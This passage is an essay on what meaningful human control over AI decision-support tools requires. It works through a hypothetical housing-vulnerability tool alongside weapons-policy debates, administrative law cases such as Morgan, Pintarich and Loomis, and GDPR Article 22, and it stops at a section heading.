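# Meaningful human control over AI decision support: the authority, information and freedom to refuse that a human decision requires

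## What it means to act on a machine's recommendation

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, summary or recommended action and leaves the formal decision to that person. Banks use such systems on loan applications, hospitals use them to flag patients who may deteriorate, and armed forces use them to propose targets. The person who reads the output and accepts, changes or rejects it is the reviewer, and the loan applicant, patient or possible target is the affected person. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have real, not merely nominal, control over what a system brings about. The dispute over decision support is about what a reviewer must have for their approval to count as such control.

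Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it can select a target and fire without further human action. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish decision support from such systems by the operator's role, because decision support offers advice that its designers give the operator the power to accept, revise or reject. They add that operators can still lose control in practice, even though every decision support system formally gives them this power. Data protection law likewise treats a decision as "solely automated" when no person had a meaningful part in it, even if an official formally approved the result.

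### A housing decision

The following sections use a hypothetical case. An English council employs a housing officer to decide applications from homeless people. Under the Housing Act 1996, a single adult with no children often has a right to accommodation only if they are "vulnerable" because of old age, mental illness, disability or some other special reason. The Supreme Court held in *Hotak v Southwark* (2015) that the applicant must be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person who becomes homeless. The council has bought a tool that processes the application form, the medical letters and the council's own records, then recommends "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" to the officer, who makes the decision.

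The tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, meaning that a careful assessor with the whole file and time to interview the applicant would have reached the other answer. The officer does not know which 100 these are. They include two kinds of mistake, which are not equally bad. Wrongly turning someone away may leave a sick person on the street, while wrongly accepting someone uses up a flat that somebody else needed more.

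The form in which the software presents its result changes the officer's task. Suppose the tool estimates the probability that an applicant is vulnerable. An officer who sees a score of 0.45 still has to decide whether that is high enough to treat the applicant as vulnerable. If the supplier has fixed the cut-off at 0.5 and the screen shows only the recommendation, the officer sees "not vulnerable" for an applicant at 0.49 and for one at 0.03, and can't tell which case is borderline. The supplier has then made part of the decision, probably without meeting any applicant.

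A ranking compares each applicant with the other people who applied that week, whereas the law compares the applicant with an ordinary person who becomes homeless. In a week when most applicants are very ill, someone who clearly qualifies may rank near the bottom.

Summaries look the most modest of these outputs, and I am not sure they are.

A tool that condenses forty pages of medical letters into one paragraph makes no recommendation, but if the paragraph omits a hospital admission, even a careful officer will reason from an incomplete account, with no sign that anything is missing. Amoroso and colleagues connect this kind of failure with a habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", in which people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat the rest as if it did not exist. A stated recommendation may influence people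 through anchoring, in which later judgements stay closer to a starting point than they otherwise would. Both are proposed explanations of why people go along with such tools and do not measure how often they do.

### Where the phrase came from

"Meaningful human control" began in a campaign against weapons that need no reviewer at all. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a policy paper by a British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it too vague, since even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission. The organisation asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, and listed three requirements:

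- information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and the reason why any object has come up as a target;
- a positive action by a human operator to start the attack;
- accountability for the outcome among those who assess the information and carry out the attack.

In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) stated that control must, at a minimum, be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's instruction.

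In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, asked for a stricter standard that included "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of suspending the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that armies have fought without these things since at least the catapult, whose stones could not be called back in flight. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers to know what is there, but Horowitz and Scharre count that pilot as in control. They contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, that person has fired it without understanding what the press will do.

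Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use. The pilot and the button-presser both act on a machine's signal, but they differ in that the pilot can weigh the signal against other knowledge and hold fire. The third component also covers work that engineers and trainers must finish before any operator makes a decision.

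The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to leave out the words "over individual attacks". Without them, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over certain of its functions, or over each attack. The same ambiguity arises in the housing office, where a council may control its tool well, by testing it every month and correcting its faults, while no officer controls any particular decision.

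States were more receptive to meaningful human control than to a ban on autonomous weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: the idea left room for some autonomy in weapons, non-specialists could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. Researchers in other fields have also adopted it, and *Meaningful human control*, by Zgonnikov and Siebert, lists work on automated driving and medical decision support. Public administration often uses a related phrase. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, for example, makes "meaningful human involvement" the test of whether a decision is solely automated.

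The weapons talks have moved slowly. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The experts had dropped "meaningful" from the central requirement. Their *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the 2026 draft required "human judgement and control" and specific measures to implement it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC has kept the older phrase, which appears in the full title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days after that statement, the convention's member states agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not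 commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Even a binding treaty on these lines might barely address decision support. The experts' text concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", so a tool that proposes a target to an officer seems to fall outside it. But Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the text's scope depends on what a combination of components can do. Read literally, it could cover an analytical program merely because the program's output may feed an autonomous weapon.

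### Choosing, approving and vetoing

The phrase "human in the loop" covers most of the arrangements between full human deliberation and a machine that acts alone. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, distinguished five levels of human supervision over weapons. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the housing office.

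| Level | Sharkey's weapon | The housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The officer assesses the applicant from the file and an interview |
| 2 | Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses among them | The tool lists applicants who may be vulnerable and the officer chooses whom to accept |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | The tool recommends an answer and no letter goes out until the officer approves it |
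| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | The tool's answer goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | The tool's answer goes out |

An officer who chooses from a list has to compare the applicants on it, which takes some thought even if the list is poor. But the list directs attention to those applicants, and anyone the tool left off gets no consideration unless the officer goes back to the full set of files.

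An officer who is asked to approve a single proposal no longer compares options. The officer can agree with the proposal or resist it, and agreeing usually takes less work. Still, if the officer falls ill or runs out of time, the applicant's case stays undecided.

With a time-limited veto, a recommendation takes effect unless an officer stops it before the deadline. If the officer never opens the file, the records will look the same as if the officer had read every page and agreed. Article 36's demand for a positive human action rules out this arrangement for weapons. The arrangement also fits poorly with the definition of decision support, because recommendations can take effect without anyone's decision. A council could end up with something close to it, without changing the software, by setting a daily quota so high that officers have time only to stop the worst mistakes.

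Sharkey's worry about level 3 was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own attention and judgement. Amoroso and colleagues define it as deference to a recommendation despite warning signs, or despite contrary information that the person could have retrieved. By this definition, an officer is biased if they leave the psychiatrist's letter in the file unopened, or open it and let the recommendation outweigh it. An officer who checks the medical letters and agrees with the tool is not biased, and neither is one who accepts a mistake that nothing in the available evidence could have revealed.

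### What the reviewer needs, and what for

Three conditions bear on whether a decision is really the officer's own. The first is standing, which means a recognised role that entitles the officer to decide, along with the competence and protection needed to use it. A temporary clerk who may click "approve" but must ask a manager before doing anything else lacks standing. The second is enough information to judge the recommendation rather than merely read it. The third is room to refuse, which means the officer has the time, the means and a workable alternative needed to reject the recommendation in practice.

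The weapons papers discuss refusal less than information, perhaps because a commander who rejects a proposed target can often just not fire. The housing officer cannot respond by doing nothing, because the applicant needs an answer. An officer who rejects a recommendation of "not vulnerable" must either decide that the applicant is vulnerable or begin a fresh assessment, and both take work that accepting the recommendation does not.

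An officer ratifies a tool's recommendation by adopting it as his or her own decision, with or without examining it. Ratification becomes rubber-stamping when the officer's judgement makes no difference to the result. An officer who departs from the recommendation overrides it. Any of these decisions may be correct or incorrect, and people who call for human control sometimes want it for reasons other than getting correct answers.

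Some do want fewer errors. Suppose the officer catches *c* of the tool's 100 mistakes and wrongly overturns *s* of its 900 correct recommendations. The council then issues 100 − *c* + *s* wrong decisions, so review reduces errors only if *c* is greater than *s*. An officer who overturns one in twenty correct recommendations adds 45 errors, and must catch at least 46 of the tool's mistakes for review to reduce the total. Abbink and colleagues observe that a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and they warn against overrating human control because human involvement does not guarantee fewer errors.

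A second purpose is clear responsibility. Horowitz and Scharre describe the fear of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is answerable because no human chose it. They point to the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In the housing office, a named officer must explain the refusal to the applicant. But holding that officer responsible seems fair only if they could have known the refusal was wrong and decided differently.

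Respect for the affected person is a third purpose, and it could still matter even if the tool made no mistakes. Article 36 argued in 2013 that the laws of war require moral judgement, such as deciding how much harm to civilians is excessive, and that this is not a problem for software to solve. Deciding whether a homeless applicant is "vulnerable" is a less grave judgement, but it also involves evaluating someone's life, and the applicant may reasonably want a person to hear the case and decide. A critic can reply that the applicant would rather have the right answer than a sympathetic wrong one. That is a strong objection where the two conflict, but being heard may still have some value.

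Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, accept all three purposes and give the human operator a role for each: to act as a fail-safe, to attract accountability and to exercise moral agency. An arrangement may serve one purpose better than another. A second tool that checks the first might catch more errors than the officer does but leave nobody to answer for the result. A long interview might show the applicant respect but add mistakes.

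Much of the disagreement about what the housing officer must have comes from disagreement about these purposes. The most permissive view requires only a formal decision by a person with the legal authority to make it. A more demanding view requires that the reviewer be able to change the outcome. On this view, an officer who could never in practice depart from the tool has decided nothing. Some philosophers hold instead that a system is under control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its conduct can be traced to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. Others give most weight to accuracy and conclude that people should usually follow the more reliable system, even against their own judgement. The remaining position is that institutions, not individual reviewers, must provide control through how they choose, test, monitor and, if necessary, withdraw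 the tools their staff use.

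## The view that a person's formal decision is enough

On the most permissive view, a decision belongs to whoever has the legal authority to make it and formally does so. When the housing officer approves a recommendation of "not vulnerable", the officer has refused the application, whether they spent an hour or four seconds on the file. Even if they decided badly and a court later quashes the refusal, the officer still made the decision.

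Government lawyers argued for something close to this view in the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936). Livestock dealers had accused a cabinet member of signing an order without looking at the evidence. The lawyers replied that officials are presumed to do their duty and need only "take full legal responsibility for their decisions". If every losing party could make officials testify about how carefully they had thought, government might come to a halt.

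### Staff, summaries and instruments

Senior officials have never read everything they sign. In *Local Government Board v Arlidge* (1915), a man asked a government board to lift an order closing his London house as unfit to live in. The board refused after an inspector's report that he never saw, and he could not find out which official had decided. The House of Lords held that this was lawful. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal held that a civil servant who decides in a minister's name exercises the minister's own power. The court reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, and that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do.

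Professionals rely on instruments in much the same way. A doctor who prescribes a drug after a blood test did not run the test and may have only a rough idea of how the laboratory's machine works, yet nobody thinks the machine prescribed the drug. On this view, a housing officer who relies on software is still the author of the refusal.

One reply is that the officer can ask a colleague to explain a conclusion, and the colleague has duties and could lose their job. Another is that a blood test gives a quantity and the doctor still decides what to do about it, whereas a tool's output of "not vulnerable" is already an answer to the question the officer must decide under the Housing Act. Neither reply is conclusive. Councils also use medical advisers, who may give an opinion on that same question.

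But when a minister relies on a civil servant to decide a case, the civil servant ordinarily looks at it and makes a decision. If the housing officer approves the tool's answer without reading it, no person has considered the applicant.

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court Justice Lord Sales (2025) argues that nobody can assume that either the *Carltona* principle or a statutory power to delegate to a human covers an automated system, because legislators have very often not thought about such systems. He accepts that this may not be a significant problem where AI merely aids "an active human decision-taker", but this exception depends heavily on the human being active.

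### Whether the decider must look at the evidence

In the order at issue in the *Morgan* litigation, the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. By statute he could set such rates only after a "full hearing". The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. His order stated that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record".

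The US Supreme Court refused to treat that recital as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". On the facts alleged, the Secretary had taken responsibility for the order without hearing anything, and the argument had been heard by an assistant who took no responsibility for the order. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He meant that the person who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them. The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony. Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, and the parties could argue in writing.

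Hughes tied this duty to proceedings that resemble a trial and distinguished them from ordinary executive business. He also left open whether the Secretary could have handed the whole matter to the assistant, including signing the order. Within those limits, though, the Court directly rejected the government's argument. State courts have also drawn on the ruling. In *Big Top, Incorporated v. Hoffman*, a Colorado case of 1965, an official had ruled on a licence application without reading the transcript of a hearing held by someone else, whose findings he agreed with and ratified. The court held that an official in his position must at least read and consider the evidence.

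The stockyards case returned to the US Supreme Court two years later, with the Secretary's testimony about what he had done. According to *Morgan v. United States* (1938), he had "dipped into" the roughly 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics from time to time. He took the agencies' briefs home and read them, along with the oral argument. He discussed the case with officials in the Bureau of Animal Industry, changed a few of the rates, and signed the 180 findings the Bureau had written. Asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he replied that it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the Bureau's staff.

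That is roughly what a fairly conscientious reviewer of machine recommendations does. The Court assumed that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough, and it agreed with the government that courts should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required. But it held the order void because he had not given that hearing. The Bureau had in effect prosecuted the agencies, and they never had a chance to see its proposed findings and answer them. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court instead stressed that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings on his own consideration of the evidence. So the opinions leave some doubt about how much of the fault lay in keeping the proposed findings from the agencies and how much in the Secretary's reliance on the Bureau's judgement.

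Before the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary had set new rates for the disputed years, and the agencies' lawyers had questioned him at trial about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge in that way, and Frankfurter thought the administrative process deserved equal respect. Federal courts have consistently followed Frankfurter, as the appeal judge Donald Russell observed in 1991, although they allow exceptions, such as when there is a strong showing of bad faith.

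An American official who decides a case of this kind therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but people who suspect a breach can seldom question the official, who is the only witness. This restriction gives the formal view only limited support, because a court that declines to look for a breach has not held that the official has no duty. Frankfurter also objected specifically to cross-examining the decider, and his objection does not obviously rule out using a computer log as evidence that a housing officer opened none of the documents.

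### A letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia did consider what an official had been thinking, and this helped the tax office that employed him. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest charges, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke to Pintarich by telephone in early December 2014. Celantano noted that Pintarich must pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "be all over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

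Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and describing it as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, and the tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest. It later refused to waive most of the interest.

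All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that, on the letter's natural reading, the office had accepted the lump sum in full discharge of the debt, but he lost by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires an official to reach a conclusion and some outward act to express it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and the office had therefore made no decision that Pintarich could hold it to. Celantano also believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that this might look unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

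Justice Kerr dissented. Celantano had authority, was doing his job, and had deliberately caused a letter to go out that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr thought the position would be no different if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a mistake in it, and signed it without checking. If officials may disown a decision by saying they privately meant something else, nobody can safely rely on a letter from the government, and in this case a bank had lent money because of one. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. The idea that a decision involves human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since some Australian statutes already allow computer programs to make decisions in an agency's name. He accepted, however, that a person may safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no authority to issue one.

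Kerr's dissent is about the best defence of the formal view that a judge has written, and it is hard to reject on these facts. The requirement for human thought protected the tax office here, although people who call for it usually hope it will protect the individual from the machine. If the housing officer sent out an acceptance that the tool had generated and nobody had read, an applicant might give up a hostel bed because of it. The council could then argue, on the majority's reasoning, that it had never accepted the applicant.

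The dissent also suggests a narrower version of the formal view. Kerr distinguished a decision from a valid decision, and noted that many defective decisions have practical effect until a court sets them aside. A defender can therefore hold that the officer's approval settles what the council has decided, and that the council cannot disown it, while leaving open whether the officer decided lawfully. This position is sensible, but it isn't the law that the majority applied, since they held that an official letter sent by an authorised officer did not amount to a decision.

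### A decision that someone else has made

Unlike the decision in *Pintarich*, the decision in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) involved thought, but it still failed. H Lavender and Son, a gravel company, wanted to dig on good farmland in Surrey. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. He dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was not to release such land for mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture was opposed, as he was in this case.

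Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. Parliament had given the appeal to one minister, and that minister's policy had let another settle it.

The Minister of Housing would have passed both parts of the *Pintarich* test, because he had reached a conclusion and expressed it in a letter. He also had full authority to do so. But he had arranged the process so that he had nothing left to weigh once the objection arrived. A council that told its officers to refuse every applicant whom the tool labels "not vulnerable" would make the same mistake, even if a properly authorised officer signed every refusal.

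English courts accept, however, that adopting someone else's judgement can be a lawful exercise of one's own. In 2005 Ealing council objected when the Audit Commission, which rated local authorities' performance, proposed to use another body's assessment of the council. The Court of Appeal held that this was lawful because the other body had the appropriate skills. The difference from *Lavender* may be that the Commission was working out a scheme for grading councils in general, whereas the minister was hearing one company's appeal. A housing applicant's case seems closer to the gravel company's, because the legal test is whether that particular person is vulnerable.

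### Scores in court and judgement in war

In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to define how much a machine may contribute to a decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not properly challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret.

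The court ruled against him. It held that a judge may consider a risk score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret and that the scores are based on data about groups.

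The *Loomis* ruling seems to support the formal view, because a judge with legal authority still decided the sentence, even though the judge could not see how the program had arrived at its scores. But the court also asked for independent reasons, which are more than a signature, and it is hard to tell whether a judge has met that standard. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. That would mean the score made no difference, but people are sometimes wrong about their own reasoning, and it is hard to see how anyone would find out if he was.

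American defence policy uses a looser formula. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not fix a level, and American diplomats have explained at the UN talks that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The 2023 text also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, and requires the people who authorise or operate weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. It does not require a person to approve each target. The Directive may have been revised since 2023.

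The 2023 text of the Directive covers decision support only in marginal cases. It covers a semi-autonomous weapon that points out possible targets to its operator, as long as the operator keeps control over which of them to engage. A separate program that ranks targets on a screen at headquarters is not obviously a weapon system, so it may fall outside the Directive. Even where the formula applies, it requires only that a system be designed to "allow" a commander to exercise judgement, so a system can meet the requirement even when the commander exercises none.

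### What an English court might now ask

Lord Sales's lecture is a good guide to how a senior English judge currently sees these questions, though it is not binding on any court and he hedges most of what he says. He accepts that officials may take advice from people or software, provided that the adviser does not dictate the decision, and he recalls a 1992 case about a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for the advice of others. He gives three conditions under which using an automated system could be lawful. The human decision-maker must be able to show meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture, must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and must have considered all the relevant data.

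These conditions require much more than formal approval. They also nearly reverse the presumption on which the American government relied in 1936, that the official had done the work, because Sales would require the official to be able to show it. In an earlier paper, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) went further and suggested that if an authority cannot explain how a system that made or helped make a decision works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to take it again.

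He is especially doubtful about software where the law calls for an evaluation, such as whether a person is "of good character". "Vulnerable" seems to call for the same kind of evaluation. He also says human decision-makers may be particularly important in social housing allocation, as "safety-valves" who can produce a fair result in an unusual case. Practising lawyers seem to expect litigation along these lines. *Decision making machines?*, a presentation by two English barristers (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), lists unlawful delegation and the fettering of discretion among the challenges that AI-generated decisions will raise.

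The formal view is most defensible as a presumption. A court or an applicant can treat the officer's approval as the officer's decision until there is reason to doubt it. Government probably could not function otherwise, and Kerr's dissent shows why people who receive official letters also need something like this presumption. But it puts anyone who is wrongly refused at a disadvantage. If the housing officer approves all 1,000 recommendations without reading them, the 100 wrong ones carry the same signature as the 900 right ones, and an applicant cannot easily find out what the officer did. The signature also cannot show whether the officer had the authority and competence to change the decision, because that depends on what would have happened if the officer had disagreed.

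## The view that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome

Suppose the housing officer had read the file and disagreed with the tool. If the refusal would still have gone out, the officer's signature shows only who handled the case. People who object to the formal view on these grounds think a decision is human only if the person making it has the power to change the result and understands enough to know when to use that power.

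Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) state such conditions more exactly than most in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Their team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists treats "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing and takes its main purpose to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and the person knows about the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to. From this they derive four conditions: causal power, knowledge (or "epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions.

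### The four conditions in the housing office

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has it if changing "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable" gets the applicant a place to live. The officer does not need to be able to switch the tool off. A factory robot may need a stop button, but Sterz and colleagues think that for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier.

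They exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. If a manager reviews every acceptance that contradicts the tool and always restores the tool's answer, the officer's "vulnerable" button is a pseudo-option. An option can also be real but unattractive, such as a fresh assessment that takes all afternoon. An officer with forty files due by five o'clock may see little difference between that and a pseudo-option.

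The officer only needs to know enough to tell that something may be wrong and what would correct it. This includes the legal test of vulnerability and some facts about the software. If the tool cannot read handwritten letters, an officer who has not been told this has no reason to take extra care with files that contain them.

Self-control means that the officer can choose any available course and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues apply it to attention too. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An officer on the three-hundredth approval of the week may also be unable to stay attentive, and whoever designed the job is then at fault.

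An officer could meet all three of these conditions and still want mainly to clear the queue. The fourth condition is fitting intentions, meaning intentions that suit the role. Sterz and colleagues see a particular danger where the same person uses a system to make decisions and must guard against its faults. They describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Nearly every reviewer of decision support has this double role. The housing officer, for example, has to catch wrongful refusals while working for a council that is short of flats. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on co-design workshops, applies the four conditions to job design and suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, although such work could not stop someone with a conflicting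 interest.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a legal definition. Their argument is still awkward for employers, because a council that gives its officers too little information to catch mistakes also loses its grounds for blaming them. Responsibility then shifts towards the managers who could have arranged things differently.

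### Whether one condition can make up for another

Each of the four conditions is necessary, so an officer who understands the tool perfectly but cannot depart from it is not an effective reviewer. But Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave the thresholds to context. This seems to allow some trade-offs between conditions once each has reached a minimum, which they do not specify.

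Suppose the tool makes 100 mistakes. An officer who recognises 60 of them and succeeds in changing four out of five of those corrects 48. Another officer who recognises 80 but can change only three out of five also corrects 48. More knowledge makes up for less power here, but an officer who entirely lacked either would correct nothing.

The power to override does not make up for ignorance in the same way. An officer who is free to override any recommendation but cannot tell which are wrong might overturn one in ten at random. On average, this would correct 10 of the 100 mistakes and reverse 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. The council would then have 180 wrong decisions instead of 100, and more if the officer overrode more often.

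The arithmetic also assumes that power and knowledge vary independently. They may not, because an officer who expects every override to fail has little reason to open the psychiatrist's letter. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This is only indirect evidence, since people can feel less knowledgeable without knowing less.

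A team might divide the conditions among its members, so that a medical adviser understands the letters, an analyst understands the software, and the officer has the authority. The definition in Sterz and colleagues applies to individuals, though they say it could be adapted to groups. Dividing the conditions this way looks workable if the adviser and the analyst can tell the officer what they know before the letter goes out. Otherwise nobody combines the knowledge and authority that the decision needs.

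Philosophers have a more basic objection, that responsibility may not require the power to change an outcome. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes someone who stands ready to force a man to act in a certain way but never has to, because the man does it for his own reasons. Frankfurt thought the man was responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. The council's equivalent would be a program that changes any "vulnerable" back to "not vulnerable" overnight. If an officer who has never heard of the program interviews the applicant, studies the whole file and refuses, the refusal does look like the officer's own decision.

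Frankfurt's point seems right about the single refusal. But the officer handles 1,000 applications, and whenever the officer would have accepted someone against the tool's advice, the program intervenes and the applicant is refused. So a person may be the author of one decision without having had the power to change it, but applicants as a group still need the officer to have that power. Lawyers who insist that the officer have it mostly want to protect applicants.

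### Article 22 and the token gesture

European law uses a version of this requirement to distinguish solely automated decisions from others. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which may include a right to obtain human intervention.

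Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations could put a person at the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. The European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible for it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Lord Sales's three conditions for English officials follow these guidelines closely.

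"Authority" covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and "competence" covers much of what they call knowledge. The guidelines offer less on self-control and nothing obvious on intentions.

According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, human review matters in data protection law for two reasons. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations may have to carry it out to comply with the law. A council therefore has a motive to overstate its officers' involvement, because a meaningful review before the decision frees it from the duties that apply to solely automated decisions.

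In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list when organisations may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so adopting it would not settle how much human involvement is enough.

### A score that counted as the decision

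SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that doing so automatically is profiling. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter a contract, the score already affects the person significantly. The agency's calculation was therefore itself an automated decision.

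One practical reason was to avoid a gap in the law's protection. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's step would be mere preparation. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would generally be unable to.

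The court looked at how heavily the lender relied on the number in practice, and its judgment does not depend on bank staff having lacked the authority to lend. A housing officer with every formal power could therefore fail this kind of test by treating the tool's answer as final.

The phrase "in almost all cases" is difficult to apply, though. A perfect reviewer of the council's tool would agree with it 900 times in 1,000. If the tool were wrong only 10 times in 1,000, the same reviewer would agree in 99% of cases, which would look like heavy dependence even though the work was careful. The judgment also concerned three parties, and there is no similar gap where the council both runs the tool and sends the letter. A court would be unlikely to ignore the reasoning because of that difference alone, but the case does not decide the point.

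### Britain's looser rule and its exception

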